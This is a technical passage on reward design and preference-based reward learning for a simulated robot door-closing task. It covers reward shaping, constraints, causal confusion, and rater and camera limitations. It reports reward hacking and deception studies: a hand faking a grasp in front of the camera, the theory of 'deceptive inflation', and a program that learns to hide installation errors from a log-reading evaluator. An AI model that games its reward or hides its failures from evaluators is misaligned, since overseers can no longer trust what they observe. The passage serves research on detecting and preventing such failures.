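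In a study of 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues found that participants picked a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often when they could see the coefficient. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), found that it also helped people write better rewards for a simulated lunar lander, though the work remained laborious. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls checking by hand for unintended incentives impractical in a domain as complex as driving. A door is much simpler, but even there an audit covers only the behaviours somebody thought of.

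### Rewriting the Door Close reward

The following revisions keep the earlier invented figures of 3 points per step while the door is open and 10 once it is shut. The careful arm grips the handle at step 60 and shuts the door at step 100.

#### A grasp condition

A bonus of b points for every step in which the gripper holds the handle doesn't prevent slamming, because the robot can slam the door and then take hold of the handle. If it is holding the handle by step 60, it collects the bonus for the same 440 steps as the careful arm and keeps its 560-point lead, however large b is.

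The designer could then restrict the bonus to steps when the door is open. The careful arm would collect it for 40 steps and earn 4,300 + 40b, which beats the slam only if b is above 14. But a robot that takes the handle and then stands still earns 3 + b per step for the rest of the episode, which is more than the 10 per step for a shut door once b is above 7. So no value of b makes the careful grasp the best policy, because any bonus large enough for it to beat the slam also makes it more rewarding to hold the handle and never close the door.

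There is a standard way to add a hint that the robot can't collect indefinitely, called potential-based shaping:

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here Φ is a score for the state, say 5 when the gripper holds the handle and 0 otherwise. The robot gains about 5 points when it takes hold and loses 5 when it lets go. It also loses a little while standing still with the handle, because γ is below 1. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, over an unlimited horizon, this shaping does not change the ranking of behaviours that share the same starting conditions. Shaping may therefore help the robot find the handle, but the slam still ranks first, so a designer who requires the handle has to change the ranking.

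One way is to record whether the gripper was holding the handle when the door began to move. The reward for a shut door is then 10 per step if the gripper was holding the handle and 3 if it wasn't. The program can add this record to the state as a fortieth number, so the reward still depends only on the present state. Slamming the door now earns 1,500 in total, and the careful grasp still earns 4,300.

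This prevents both the slam and the late grasp, but the robot can still take the handle and fling the door shut. If the door shuts at step 65, the fling earns 4,545, which is 245 more than the careful grasp. A test for "holding" based only on the hand's position and the gripper's opening might also accept a gripper half-closed beside the handle.

#### A contact-force penalty

The next addition is a penalty for hard contact. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalise sudden increases in force instead of force itself, since pushing anything heavy takes force. They define the impact at step t as

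$$m_t = \max(0,\; f_{t+1} - f_t),$$

where f is the force at a sensor on the robot. The penalty for each sensor is

$$-\frac{m_t}{1 + e^{-2(m_t - 2)}},$$

which is small for impacts well below 2 newtons and close to the full impact well above that. A robot that goes from 0 to 20 newtons in one step loses about 20 points. If it builds up the same force over 20 steps, it loses about 2.4.

If the fling jerks the handle with 50 newtons in a single step, the penalty is about 50 points. That is too little to cancel the 245-point lead, so the designer has to multiply the penalty by at least 5.

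The robot can now avoid the penalty by building up force gradually and letting go of the handle while the door is swinging. The door hits the frame just as hard, but the sensors are on the hand, which is no longer touching the door.

A penalty for contact can also teach the robot to touch nothing. Huang and colleagues found that policies trained on the task reward plus this penalty reliably got stuck avoiding all contact, because they incurred the penalty before they had ever earned the task reward. The audit would not catch this, since avoiding the door earns only 500 points. To encourage the robot to explore contact, they added a reward for impacts it predicted badly, weighted towards gentle ones. Their task reward was sparse, so the penalty's effect may be weaker on Door Close, where the robot earns something as soon as the door starts to close.

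#### A speed limit

The last addition limits the door's speed so that the door takes at least 40 steps to swing shut. Flinging the door breaks the limit whether or not the robot's hand is still on it. If the robot keeps to the limit, the quickest way to earn 10 points per step is now to grasp the handle at step 60 and shut the door at step 100, as the designer intended.

The limit has to apply to the door, because a limit on the hand would allow the robot to shove the door and let go. Even with the limit on the door, the arm can still lunge at the handle, and only the force penalty discourages that.

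With all three additions, the careful grasp earns 4,300, the gentle push earns 1,500, the slam earns 1,500 minus penalties, and the arm that misses earns 500. This order matches the designer's, so the coefficient rises from 0 to 1, at least for these four behaviours.

If a designer only wanted to protect the door, adding the speed limit to the original reward would have been enough. With that change alone, the gentle push earns the most reward of these behaviours, and the designer doesn't need to detect a grasp.

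### Penalties and hard constraints

Even with a penalty for doing the task in the wrong manner, the robot sometimes scores highest by doing it that way. Flinging the door saves 35 steps at 7 points each, or 245 points, so a 100-point penalty for speeding would not deter it.

Working out the right price can give an alarming answer. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* does it by asking what risk the designer would accept. Suppose the designer would rather leave the door open than have more than one closing in ten end in a slam. At exactly one in ten, the two options should have equal value:

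$$500 = 0.9 \times 4300 + 0.1 \times G_{\text{slam}},$$

which gives the slam a return of −33,700. A penalty of that size would very likely teach the robot to stay away from the door. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

A constraint sets a limit instead of a price. Training looks for the highest return J among policies whose violations C stay within a limit d:

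$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d.$$

The designer can then state the limit in newtons or metres per second, without converting it into points. Many algorithms turn the constraint back into a penalty and adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal use this technique to protect the outcome. They separate the task reward from the heuristic terms, which are hints about how to do the task, and require the policy to do at least as well on the task as one trained on the hints alone. If it does worse, the task reward gets more weight. Across 29 simulated robot tasks, their method scored 1.13 on a scale where 1 is the performance of the policy trained on hints alone, while adding the two rewards together scored 0.84. Potential-based shaping scored 0.02, so its theoretical guarantee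 helped little when training was limited.

In the door example, their constraint would discourage the robot from holding the handle without ever closing the door, but not from slamming it, since a slam also completes the task. To discourage slamming, the designer has to specify in the constraint how the door should be closed.

Constraints are also hard to specify well. Huang and colleagues point out that a cap on motor torque must allow the highest force the task needs, such as for turning a stiff lever, so it allows that force everywhere else too. A cap on total force requires knowing in advance how little force is enough. A constraint on the average over episodes can still be met when one closing in ten is violent, if the other nine are gentle.

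The strictest option is to end the episode at the first violation. This makes a robot that flings the door lose more than 4,000 points, but it also ends many episodes early for a robot still learning to touch the door.

Designers can also impose a manner this way without noticing. A standard walking task for a simulated humanoid ends the episode when the torso drops too low, partly to save computing time. Dharna and colleagues report that when researchers removed this rule to see what other gaits would appear, the robot immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The rule had been keeping the robot upright, so the task statement should have included it.

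A hard limit suits the force applied to the door, because the door dents above a certain force. Wear on the arm is better handled with a penalty, since a little is acceptable but less is always better.

Requirements on either outcome or manner can be too strict. A student project for a Stanford course tested penalties for large and abrupt movements on two simulated arm tasks. On a sliding task, the rate of abrupt movements fell from 14.3% to 4.8%, while the success rate barely changed (64% to 62%). On a task that required picking up an object, the success rate fell from 52% to 3%, perhaps because a grasp needs quick corrections. The project based its safety figures on the robot's commands, not on contact forces.

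### Written rewards that came apart from success

Some of Meta-World's first rewards never led to a high success rate. McLean and colleagues trained the same algorithms on the first set of rewards and on the second. On a set of ten tasks, one algorithm's success rate rose from 26.2% with the first set to 73.6% with the second, and another's rose from 61.4% to 83.2%. This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, but weak evidence of shortcuts, because they attribute the gap mainly to the first rewards differing greatly in size between tasks, which made learning harder.

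The Door Open task is a closer parallel. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that their method earned the highest return on this task but had a relatively low success rate. On one dataset, it succeeded 34.3% of the time, against 44.1% for a rival method. They conclude that the reward is imprecise enough for a policy to exploit.

They don't describe what the robot did, but it could have learned to open the door only partway. The Door Open reward gives 2 points for a hand at the handle and up to 8 more as the door opens. A policy that opens the door fully half the time and otherwise only reaches the handle would average about 6 points per step. A policy that always opens the door three-quarters of the way could earn about 8 and never succeed.

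Rewards written in a hurry vary even more. Lee, Hong and Agrawal asked twelve graduate students to write a reward for training a robot arm to open a cabinet. The students could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward. With ordinary training, five of the final rewards beat the benchmark's heavily engineered one, but four did no better than random movement. Two of those four had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the robot earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. The students could have caught this mistake before training by checking the easiest way to maximise that term.

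Language models make similar omissions. In the Stanford student project, GPT-4o wrote a reward for the sliding task based on distance to the goal, with a small penalty on effort and no bonus for success. A near miss earned almost as much as a hit, and the robot succeeded 14% of the time. After GPT-4o revised the reward using results from training, success rose to 64%, and the correlation between an episode's reward and its success rose from 0.28 to 0.87. This correlation is easy to compute in any run, but it would not expose a slammed door, because slamming the door earns a high reward and counts as a success.

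### What to record in every run

A slam shows up only in measurements of manner, which the designer should log alongside return and success:

| Measure | Where it comes from | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force, and the largest rise in one step | physics engine | slamming, jerking the handle |
| Door speed on reaching the frame | door position at successive steps | shoving the door and letting go |
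| Share of the door's movement made with the handle in the gripper | hand, gripper and door positions | pushing elsewhere on the door |
| Time in contact with the handle | physics engine | holding the handle without closing the door |
| Number of times the door reopens | door position | collecting a progress reward repeatedly |

Averages can hide the behaviour that matters, so the log should also keep the worst episodes. Splitting the successes by manner is more informative than reporting manner over all episodes. "Ninety successes, twelve of them with the handle" describes a policy that mostly pushes, whereas very different policies could produce the same average contact time.

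At least one measure should stay out of the reward. Once the robot earns or loses points for the force on its hand, training will lower that force by whatever means work, including letting go of the door before it hits the frame. Measuring the force between the door and the frame would still detect the impact.

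## Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward

A reward model can match every choice a person made and still score slamming a door as highly as closing it by the handle. The simplest cause is that closing the door and holding the handle always occur together in the clips, so the person's choices can't show which of the two they cared about.

### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a reward model looks at only two features of a clip. Let d be 1 if the door ends up closed and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be 1 if the gripper holds the handle and 0 if it doesn't. The clip's score is

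$$\hat r = w_d\, d + w_h\, h,$$

and fitting the model means choosing the two weights. Suppose also that the clips come from an arm that someone has already taught to use the handle, with some random failures mixed in. Every clip with a closed door then shows a held handle, and every other clip shows neither.

A person who compares a good clip with a failed one picks the good one. Its total is w_d + w_h and the failed clip's total is 0, so the loss under the Bradley-Terry model is

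$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(w_d + w_h)}\right).$$

Two good clips have equal totals whatever the weights are, and so do two failures, so comparing them can't help determine the weights. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights. If the sum is 4, the model predicts the person's choice with probability 0.982 and the loss is 0.018, whether the weights are (4, 0), (2, 2) or (0, 4). Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable, and more clips from the same arm would not separate them.

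The difference appears when the robot slams the door, which gives d = 1 and h = 0:

| Weights (door, handle) | Loss on the collected pairs | Score for a grasp | Score for a slam | Loss if a person prefers a grasp to a slam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.018 | 4 | 4 | 0.693 |
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | 4 | 2 | 0.127 |
| (0, 4) | 0.018 | 4 | 0 | 0.018 |

The last column shows the effect of one new comparison, between a slam and a grasp. The door is closed in both, so their totals differ only by w_h. If the person chooses the grasp, (4, 0) becomes the worst fit of the three.

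That comparison alone favours (0, 4), which wrongly gives 4 points to an arm that holds the handle of an open door. To correct this, the person also has to compare a grasp that closes the door with one that doesn't. With one pair of each kind, the total loss is 0.27 for (2, 2) and 0.73 for each of the others.

Without such comparisons, the training procedure determines the weights. If both weights start at zero, each correction raises them equally, so the fit arrives at (2, 2). A neural network isn't guaranteed to weight the two features equally. The door's position can be obtained almost directly from the state, while a grasp depends on the hand, the gripper and the handle together, so the network may well end up closer to (4, 0). A reward model pre-trained on other tasks starts from different weights and may divide the weight between the features differently.

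Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate a theorem from another paper led by Skalse, which shows that human comparisons can determine the total reward of every behaviour up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The theorem assumes that people see everything, choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and compare every possible pair often enough to reveal those probabilities. A labeller who can compare only 100 pairs is very far from meeting the last condition, so it matters a great deal which pairs they see.

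### Causal confusion in trained reward models

Causal confusion occurs when a reward model relies on a feature that accompanied the preferred behaviour but wasn't the reason for the preference. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested for it on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

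For each task, they took a policy trained on the known true reward and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones to produce episodes ranging from good to bad. A scripted teacher then compared all 52,326 pairs of 324 episodes without errors. They fitted a reward model to these labels, trained a new policy on it for a million steps, and measured that policy by the true reward. They also tested the reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 new episodes.

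| Task | New pairs judged correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues ruled out a weak training algorithm as the cause of the low success rates. On Reacher, the learned reward gave the failing policy an average of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. Training had found a policy that the reward model scored highly, but the reward model was wrong to score it above the successful one. The same was true of the other two tasks.

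The high accuracy on new pairs is not very surprising, because the new episodes came from the same mixture of skilled and random actions as the old ones and so contained the same coincidences. In the door example, all three pairs of weights would score perfectly on new clips from the same arm.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training episodes, arms that turned faster had earned slightly more true reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the new policy spun faster than any arm in the training episodes, and at those speeds the small weight produced a large reward. The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a fast-spinning folded arm far higher than either.

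In nearly all the Feeding episodes, the robot approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot earned more reward by continuing past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reward model used the right quantity, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, but learned the wrong relationship between it and the reward.

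More data helped some tasks much more than others. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success on Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but raised it on Itch Scratching only from 0% to 1.3%. On a fourth task, running with a simulated cheetah, the larger datasets produced a reward model that roughly agreed with the true reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of that reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

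#### What the reward model can observe

Tien and colleagues also varied the reward model's inputs. Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles, greatly improved results on the Reacher task. It did not help on the Feeding task, where the reward model misused an input that did affect the true reward.

Removing a relevant input from the reward model sharply reduced success. In a version of Feeding where the learned reward gave 97.3% success, hiding the food lowered it to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that also couldn't observe the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99.0% of the time. For the door, the missing input is force. If a person consistently chooses the softer closing, the reward model can only fit those choices using other inputs, such as the speed of the hand.

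Itch Scratching failed for a different reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the inputs needed to work this out but did not learn to do so. When Tien and colleagues added one input recording whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply. The earlier proposal for the written reward was to record whether the gripper was holding the handle when the door began to move. That record combines conditions in a similar way, so the designer should probably supply it to the reward model too.

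These experiments used error-free scripted labels, so they isolate failures in fitting the reward. They don't show how often those failures would occur with human labels, or with clips from a policy that is still learning.

#### Later findings

Later work found the same problem in language models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) includes a test similar to the two-feature example. The task is to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of which belong to one category. A reward model trained only on puzzles about fruit can solve them all with the rule "choose whatever isn't fruit", but that rule doesn't help with four desserts and a sauce, because none of them is fruit. Reward models trained on one category often scored no better on other categories than the 20% expected from guessing, probably because they had learned this kind of rule.

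*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) says that the length and style of an answer can raise its score without making it better. In robotics, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) treats causal confusion as an unsolved weakness of plain comparisons and has people give reasons for their choices.

### How long the clips should be

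Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, answer time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range. These clips lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds to answer. Comparing single frames worked much worse. Hejna and Sadigh lengthened PEBBLE's segments from 10 steps to 25 and asked for feedback more often. They found that the two changes together improved both PEBBLE and their own method.

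A clip length that suits the rater may still miss the behaviour that matters. Suppose a slam moves the door during steps 11 to 20 of one episode, and a careful arm moves it by the handle during steps 61 to 100 of another. A 500-step episode contains 476 possible 25-step clips. Only 20 of them include any of the slam in the first episode, and only 64 show the careful arm moving the door in the second. If the program draws one random clip from each episode, both clips show a moving door about once in 177 pairs. Someone who compares 50 pairs drawn this way has a three-in-four chance of never seeing such a pair.

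Longer clips help a little. At 100 steps, the figure is about one pair in 80, but each answer takes much longer. Starting each clip just before the door begins to move would be far more efficient, and the program can detect that moment from the door's position.

Short clips have a second drawback, which remains even if the person sees plenty of slams and always chooses the grasp. Suppose the reward model scores each step between −1 and 1, as in the Door Close study, and has learned the following scores:

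- −1 while the door is slamming
- 1 while the door moves with the handle in the gripper
- 1 for every step with the door shut
- 0 for everything else

A 25-step clip of the careful swing scores 25 and the first 25 steps of the slam score −5, so the reward model ranks the two clips as the person did. Over the whole episode, however, the slam scores −10 + 480 = 470 and the careful swing scores 40 + 400 = 440. The slam scores higher because the door is shut for 80 more steps, and a clip that begins after the door has shut looks the same in both cases.

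The person could compare whole episodes instead, but the reward model would still need to distinguish the two shut doors, which it can do only if its input records how each door closed.

### What the camera shows

In the best-known failure of this kind, a simulated robot hand placed itself in front of an object, as seen from the camera, and seemed to hold the object without doing so. OpenAI describes this first-hand in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work by Christiano and colleagues. The evaluators judged the hand by what they saw, and the policy learned to make it look like it was grasping the object. The team fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

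The post describes this in a few sentences and a short animation, and the research paper leaves it out. Neither gives the number of labels or the number of runs that ended this way. In their recent retelling, Dharna and colleagues stress that people watched from a single viewpoint. Some of the robot's random early movements probably looked like grasps, people chose those clips, and training produced more movements like them. Nothing in the account suggests that the robot had any notion of a camera.

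The same could easily happen with the door. If the arm is between the camera and the handle, a rater can't tell whether the gripper is closed or is open and pushing. A second camera on the other side would show the difference, as would an image in which the gripper changes colour on contact.

#### When people see only part of the scene

Lang and colleagues turned this problem into a theory. In their model, a person sees an observation of what happened and forms a belief about the events behind it. The person then chooses the clip with the higher expected return under that belief. The program fits its reward model as though the person had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it therefore learns

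$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\vec s))}\left[G(\vec s\,')\right],$$

where G is the true return of a sequence of states, O gives what the person sees of it, and B is the person's belief. In words, the learned reward measures how good a behaviour looks.

Suppose that closing the door by the handle is worth 4 and any other result is worth 0. A robot that fumbles half its grasps earns 2 on average when it works in full view. It could also push the door shut while its hand hides the handle from the rater, which always closes the door. If the rater believes with probability p that the gripper is holding the handle, they value this push at 4p. It therefore looks better than an honest attempt whenever p is above 0.5, though its true value is 0. Once the robot succeeds at nine grasps in ten, p has to be above 0.9. The robot is therefore most likely to learn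 the hidden push early in training, while its grasping is still poor.

The main theorem covers the general case, assuming that each sequence of states always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best is not the best, and the best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to the best policy. In deceptive inflation, people overestimate it more, which makes it look better. In overjustification, people underestimate it less, but it gives up true reward to achieve this. A hidden push is deceptive inflation. An arm that wastes time turning its gripper towards the camera, because raters doubt any grasp they can't see clearly, would be overjustification.

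Lang and colleagues ran tests on very small problems in which a program installs software and a simulated person reads only the log. The program learned to hide its errors when that person was not suspicious enough of a missing message. It stopped hiding them at the level of suspicion that Lang and colleagues had calculated.

They also considered giving the program an exact model of people's beliefs so that it could correct for them. In four small test cases, the correction led to the best policy three times, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Without the correction, none of the four cases led to the best policy.

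Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons. If p is 0.5 and raters treat the hidden hand as worth 2, the values of a hidden grasp and a hidden push must add up to 4. They could be (4, 0), (2, 2) or (0, 4), as in the two-feature example. Comparing a slam with a grasp resolved the ambiguity in that example, but here the grasp and the push look identical, so no comparison filmed from that camera can separate them.

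### What to tell the person

Christiano and colleagues published the instructions they gave their raters. The general rule was to pick the clip in which better things happen, and "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". Each task also had its own short guide. For a pendulum that could swing off the screen, raters were told to prefer a clip where they could see it standing upright to one where they couldn't see it. A rule like this removes the incentive for a robot to move out of view, because raters don't assume it is doing well when they can't see it.

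"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" includes instructions for people comparing Atari clips, which advise "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in". This is reasonable for a game, where the reward model has to score the present moment and a player's earlier luck is irrelevant. In a door-closing task, people following the same advice would ignore how the door was closed in every clip that starts after it has shut.

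A designer who wants the arm to use the handle has to tell raters so, and tell them how using the handle ranks against closing the door. "Prefer the clip that uses the handle" would favour an arm that holds the handle and does nothing over one that pushes the door shut. "Prefer the clip with the door closer to shut, and use the handle to break ties" would, in a 25-step clip, favour a slam over a careful arm that is still reaching for the handle. It would be better to describe the whole ranking (a careful grasp, then a gentle push, then a slam, then a miss) and have raters skip pairs in which one clip ends before the door moves.

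### Ties and skipped pairs

Raters usually have two ways to avoid a choice, and these affect the reward model very differently. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded any pair marked "can't tell".

Suppose a rater compares a slam and a grasp, sees that both doors are closed, and calls it a tie. In the two-feature example, the loss on that pair is smallest when the two totals are equal, which requires w_h = 0. The tie is therefore evidence for (4, 0), the weights that give the slam full marks. A tie called because the rater couldn't see the gripper still pushes the handle's weight toward zero, whereas skipping the pair leaves the weights unchanged.

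The interface in *Residual Reward Models* discouraged ties in another way, by showing five volunteers each clip's total true reward above the animation. They could use it when they weren't sure. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. But when volunteers had no firm view, relying on the total would bring the written reward back into the labels, which on Door Close would tend to favour slamming the door.

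Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a teacher should skip comparisons between poor clips. In the B-Pref experiments, Lee and colleagues used a scripted teacher that skipped a pair if both clips scored poorly for the policy's current level. On a four-legged walking task, skipping these pairs and declaring ties between similar clips each worked better than labelling every pair correctly. Tien and colleagues also tested a teacher that skipped pairs of poor episodes. Their reward model judged new pairs at least as accurately as one trained with complete labels, but the resulting policy was far worse.

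The timing of label collection may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues kept collecting labels on new behaviour throughout training, while Tien and colleagues used a fixed set, so every skipped comparison permanently removed information about bad behaviour. The reward model would then have little basis for scoring such behaviour if the policy began to produce it. Neither paper tests this explanation.

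### Which pairs to show

The program in the Door Close study looked for the pairs on which its reward model's predictions were least certain. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each of its three networks predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

This works well in the two-feature example. Suppose the three networks have settled on (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). They all give 0.98 for a good clip against a failure, so the program has no reason to pick that pair. For a grasp against a slam they give 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so the program picks that pair. But it can do this only if its memory holds both a slam and a grasp, and only if the networks differ. If all three have settled on (4, 0), they give the same answer and the program has no reason to pick the pair.

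When Hejna and Sadigh collected comparisons from people, the pairs with the most disagreement between the reward networks often looked identical. The networks compare exact numbers, so a small difference in the arm's position can change their predictions, but a person sees the arm in much the same place in both clips. Near the end of training on Window Close, one of PEBBLE's pairs showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let the expert skip pairs and chose half of the pairs at random. Their method produced pairs that were easier to judge, probably because its pre-trained reward model had already led the arm to the objects.

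Scripted teachers don't have this difficulty, since they can rank two clips whose total rewards differ only in the third decimal place, so the published comparisons of query methods are hard to apply to people. With scripted labels, Hejna and Sadigh found that choosing queries by disagreement clearly helped on Drawer Open but made no difference on some other tasks. Christiano and colleagues found that it sometimes made results worse. Lee and colleagues give the best evidence in its favour. On the four-legged walking task, it beat random choice even with a teacher that called similar clips a tie, although it drew more ties than random choice did.

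For the door, it would make sense to split the budget among random pairs, pairs chosen by disagreement from those where the door's movement visibly differs, and pairs that deliberately compare a slam with a grasp. The designer may have to produce the grasp, because a policy that has learned to slam is unlikely to try grasping.

#### When to ask

The usual remedy for a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar behaviour is to collect new labels as the policy changes, which prevented the endless rallies in Pong. Tien and colleagues tried this on their tasks. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new episodes from the current policy, compared them with one another and with the old episodes, and continued training on the enlarged set. The reward model still judged test pairs accurately, but the policy still did badly. They call this a preliminary test and don't explain the result, but it suggests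 that fresh labels may not be enough.

In the human Door Close runs, training continued after the last label, so the expert would never have seen a shortcut that the robot found after that.

### How many wrong labels are too many

Hejna and Sadigh also ran a small study with four people on a simpler task, in which an arm has to reach a target it can't observe. Each person trained one policy with PEBBLE and one with the few-shot method, giving 48 answers for each. The few-shot method did better for all four. It performed fairly well when a person's answers agreed with the true reward at least 75% of the time, but its performance began to drop when they agreed less often.

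The 75% figure is a rough indication because it comes from four people, who may also have differed in other ways, such as which pairs they happened to see. It describes a reward model with substantial relevant pre-training, so one that starts from nothing may tolerate less. In experiments by Tien and colleagues, a scripted teacher that chose by Bradley-Terry probabilities mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, yet the policies did much worse than with perfect labels. Adding more of these slightly noisy labels seemed to make the policies even worse.

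The true reward in the reaching task is the distance to the target, so someone who disagrees with it has probably made a mistake. The 75% figure therefore doesn't apply to Door Close, where someone may disagree because they noticed the slam.

### What scripted teachers can't see

A scripted teacher ranks clips by a reward function, so its labels ignore anything that reward doesn't measure. On Door Close, as the earlier figures showed, it prefers a clip of the arm slamming the door to one of the arm moving carefully that ends before the door is shut. If both clips end five steps after the door shuts, their total rewards are equal and the teacher labels them a tie.

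This prevents the one comparison that should have exposed the shortcut from doing so. In the two-feature example, choosing the slam pushes w_h below zero, and a tie keeps it at zero. More labels only reinforce the reward model's estimate that the handle is worthless, even though the model may match the teacher's answers perfectly.

Simulated mistakes don't help, because they occur just as often whether or not a clip shows the handle. People often depart from a written reward in systematic ways, which are sometimes useful. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the game's own score.

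Scripted teachers are still the right choice for some questions. Tien and colleagues could attribute their failures to the reward model only because they knew every label was correct. The same approach would work for the door task if the teacher used the rewritten reward that accounts for the handle. If a reward model can't learn to rank the grasp above the slam from thousands of those labels, a hundred answers from a person are unlikely to be enough.

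## Starting from a reward prior

A reward prior is information about the reward the designer builds in before collecting any comparisons on the new task. It can be a formula, a reward model trained on other tasks, or a set of recordings the designer already knows are poor. When a person's choices fit several rewards equally well, the prior determines which one is learned. In Door Close, for example, it can determine whether slamming the door gets as much reward as grasping it.

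### What the prior settles and what the comparisons settle

In the two-feature example, the comparisons fixed only the sum of the door's weight, w_d, and the handle's weight, w_h. Suppose that sum is 4.

Suppose the designer starts with a prior centred on (0, 2), which amounts to a guess that holding the handle matters and that a closed door is worth nothing by itself. If the prior is bell-shaped, with the same spread s for both weights, fitting the reward model means minimising

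$$L(w_d + w_h) + \frac{w_d^2 + (w_h - 2)^2}{2s^2}.$$

L is the total loss on the comparisons, and the other term grows with distance from the prior's centre. With enough comparisons, L keeps the sum of the two weights at 4, and minimising the other term gives the pair with that sum closest to the centre. The weights at the centre sum to 2, so each rises by 1, giving (1, 3). A grasp that closes the door then scores 4, and a slam scores 1.

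Other priors lead to other answers from the same comparisons:

| Centre of the prior (door, handle) | Nearest fit with a sum of 4 | Score for a slam | Score for holding the handle of an open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The comparisons determine only the sum of the weights, so the difference between them comes from the prior. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general rule that, once we know the quantities the data can determine, our beliefs about the rest are those of the prior, whatever the dataset. Ten thousand more pairs from the same arm would therefore leave the slam at 1. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) repeats a saying among statisticians that "there is no Bayesian free lunch". A prior lets the designer fit a model that the data cannot fully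 determine, but the designer then learns nothing from the data about some of its parameters.

*The Bayesian Way* adds that a parameter can move even if the data cannot identify it. Here both weights moved, from (0, 2) to (1, 3), because the prior linked them to the sum, although no comparison tested either one separately. How far each weight moves depends on the prior's spread. If the designer's uncertainty about the door's weight is twice as wide as about the handle's, the door's weight receives four-fifths of the total increase. The fit is then (1.6, 2.4), and the slam scores 1.6.

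### When the person only wants the door shut

The same prior leads to the wrong rewards if the handle doesn't matter. For a person who only wants the door shut, the right weights are (4, 0), and pushing it shut should earn the full 4. The fitted weights (1, 3) give that push only 1, but give 3 to an arm that holds the handle and leaves the door open.

This can make the robot worse at its task. Suppose it can always push the door shut, but catches the handle only three times in ten and scores nothing when it misses. Pushing earns 1, while using the handle earns 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average. Training would then favour using the handle, even though the robot would fail to close the door seven times in ten.

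The person can correct the weights by comparing a slam with a grasp and calling the pair a tie. The number of ties needed depends on the spread of the prior. With s = 1 and the sum held at 4, about five ties lower the handle's weight from 3 to 2, 17 lower it to 1, and 41 lower it to 0.5. With s = 2, a quarter as many are enough. If the person can make only 100 comparisons in total, 17 is a large share for one question, and a program that picks random pairs would rarely match a slam with a grasp that often.

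### A prior learned from other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh obtained their prior by training a reward model on ten other Meta-World tasks. They used model-agnostic meta-learning, a method that searches for starting weights from which a few small corrections lead to a good model of any one task. With ψ for the weights of the reward model and D_i for the comparisons on task i, each pre-training step is

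$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big).$$

The inner expression, ψ − α∇L(ψ, D_i), is the model after one correction on task i. The outer loss measures how well this corrected model predicts the choices on that task. The program then changes the starting weights ψ in the direction that would have improved the corrected models' predictions. It used batches of four tasks, with 32 comparisons to correct the model and 32 to test the corrected model.

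On the new task, the program applies only the inner correction:

$$\psi' \leftarrow \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_{\text{new}}).$$

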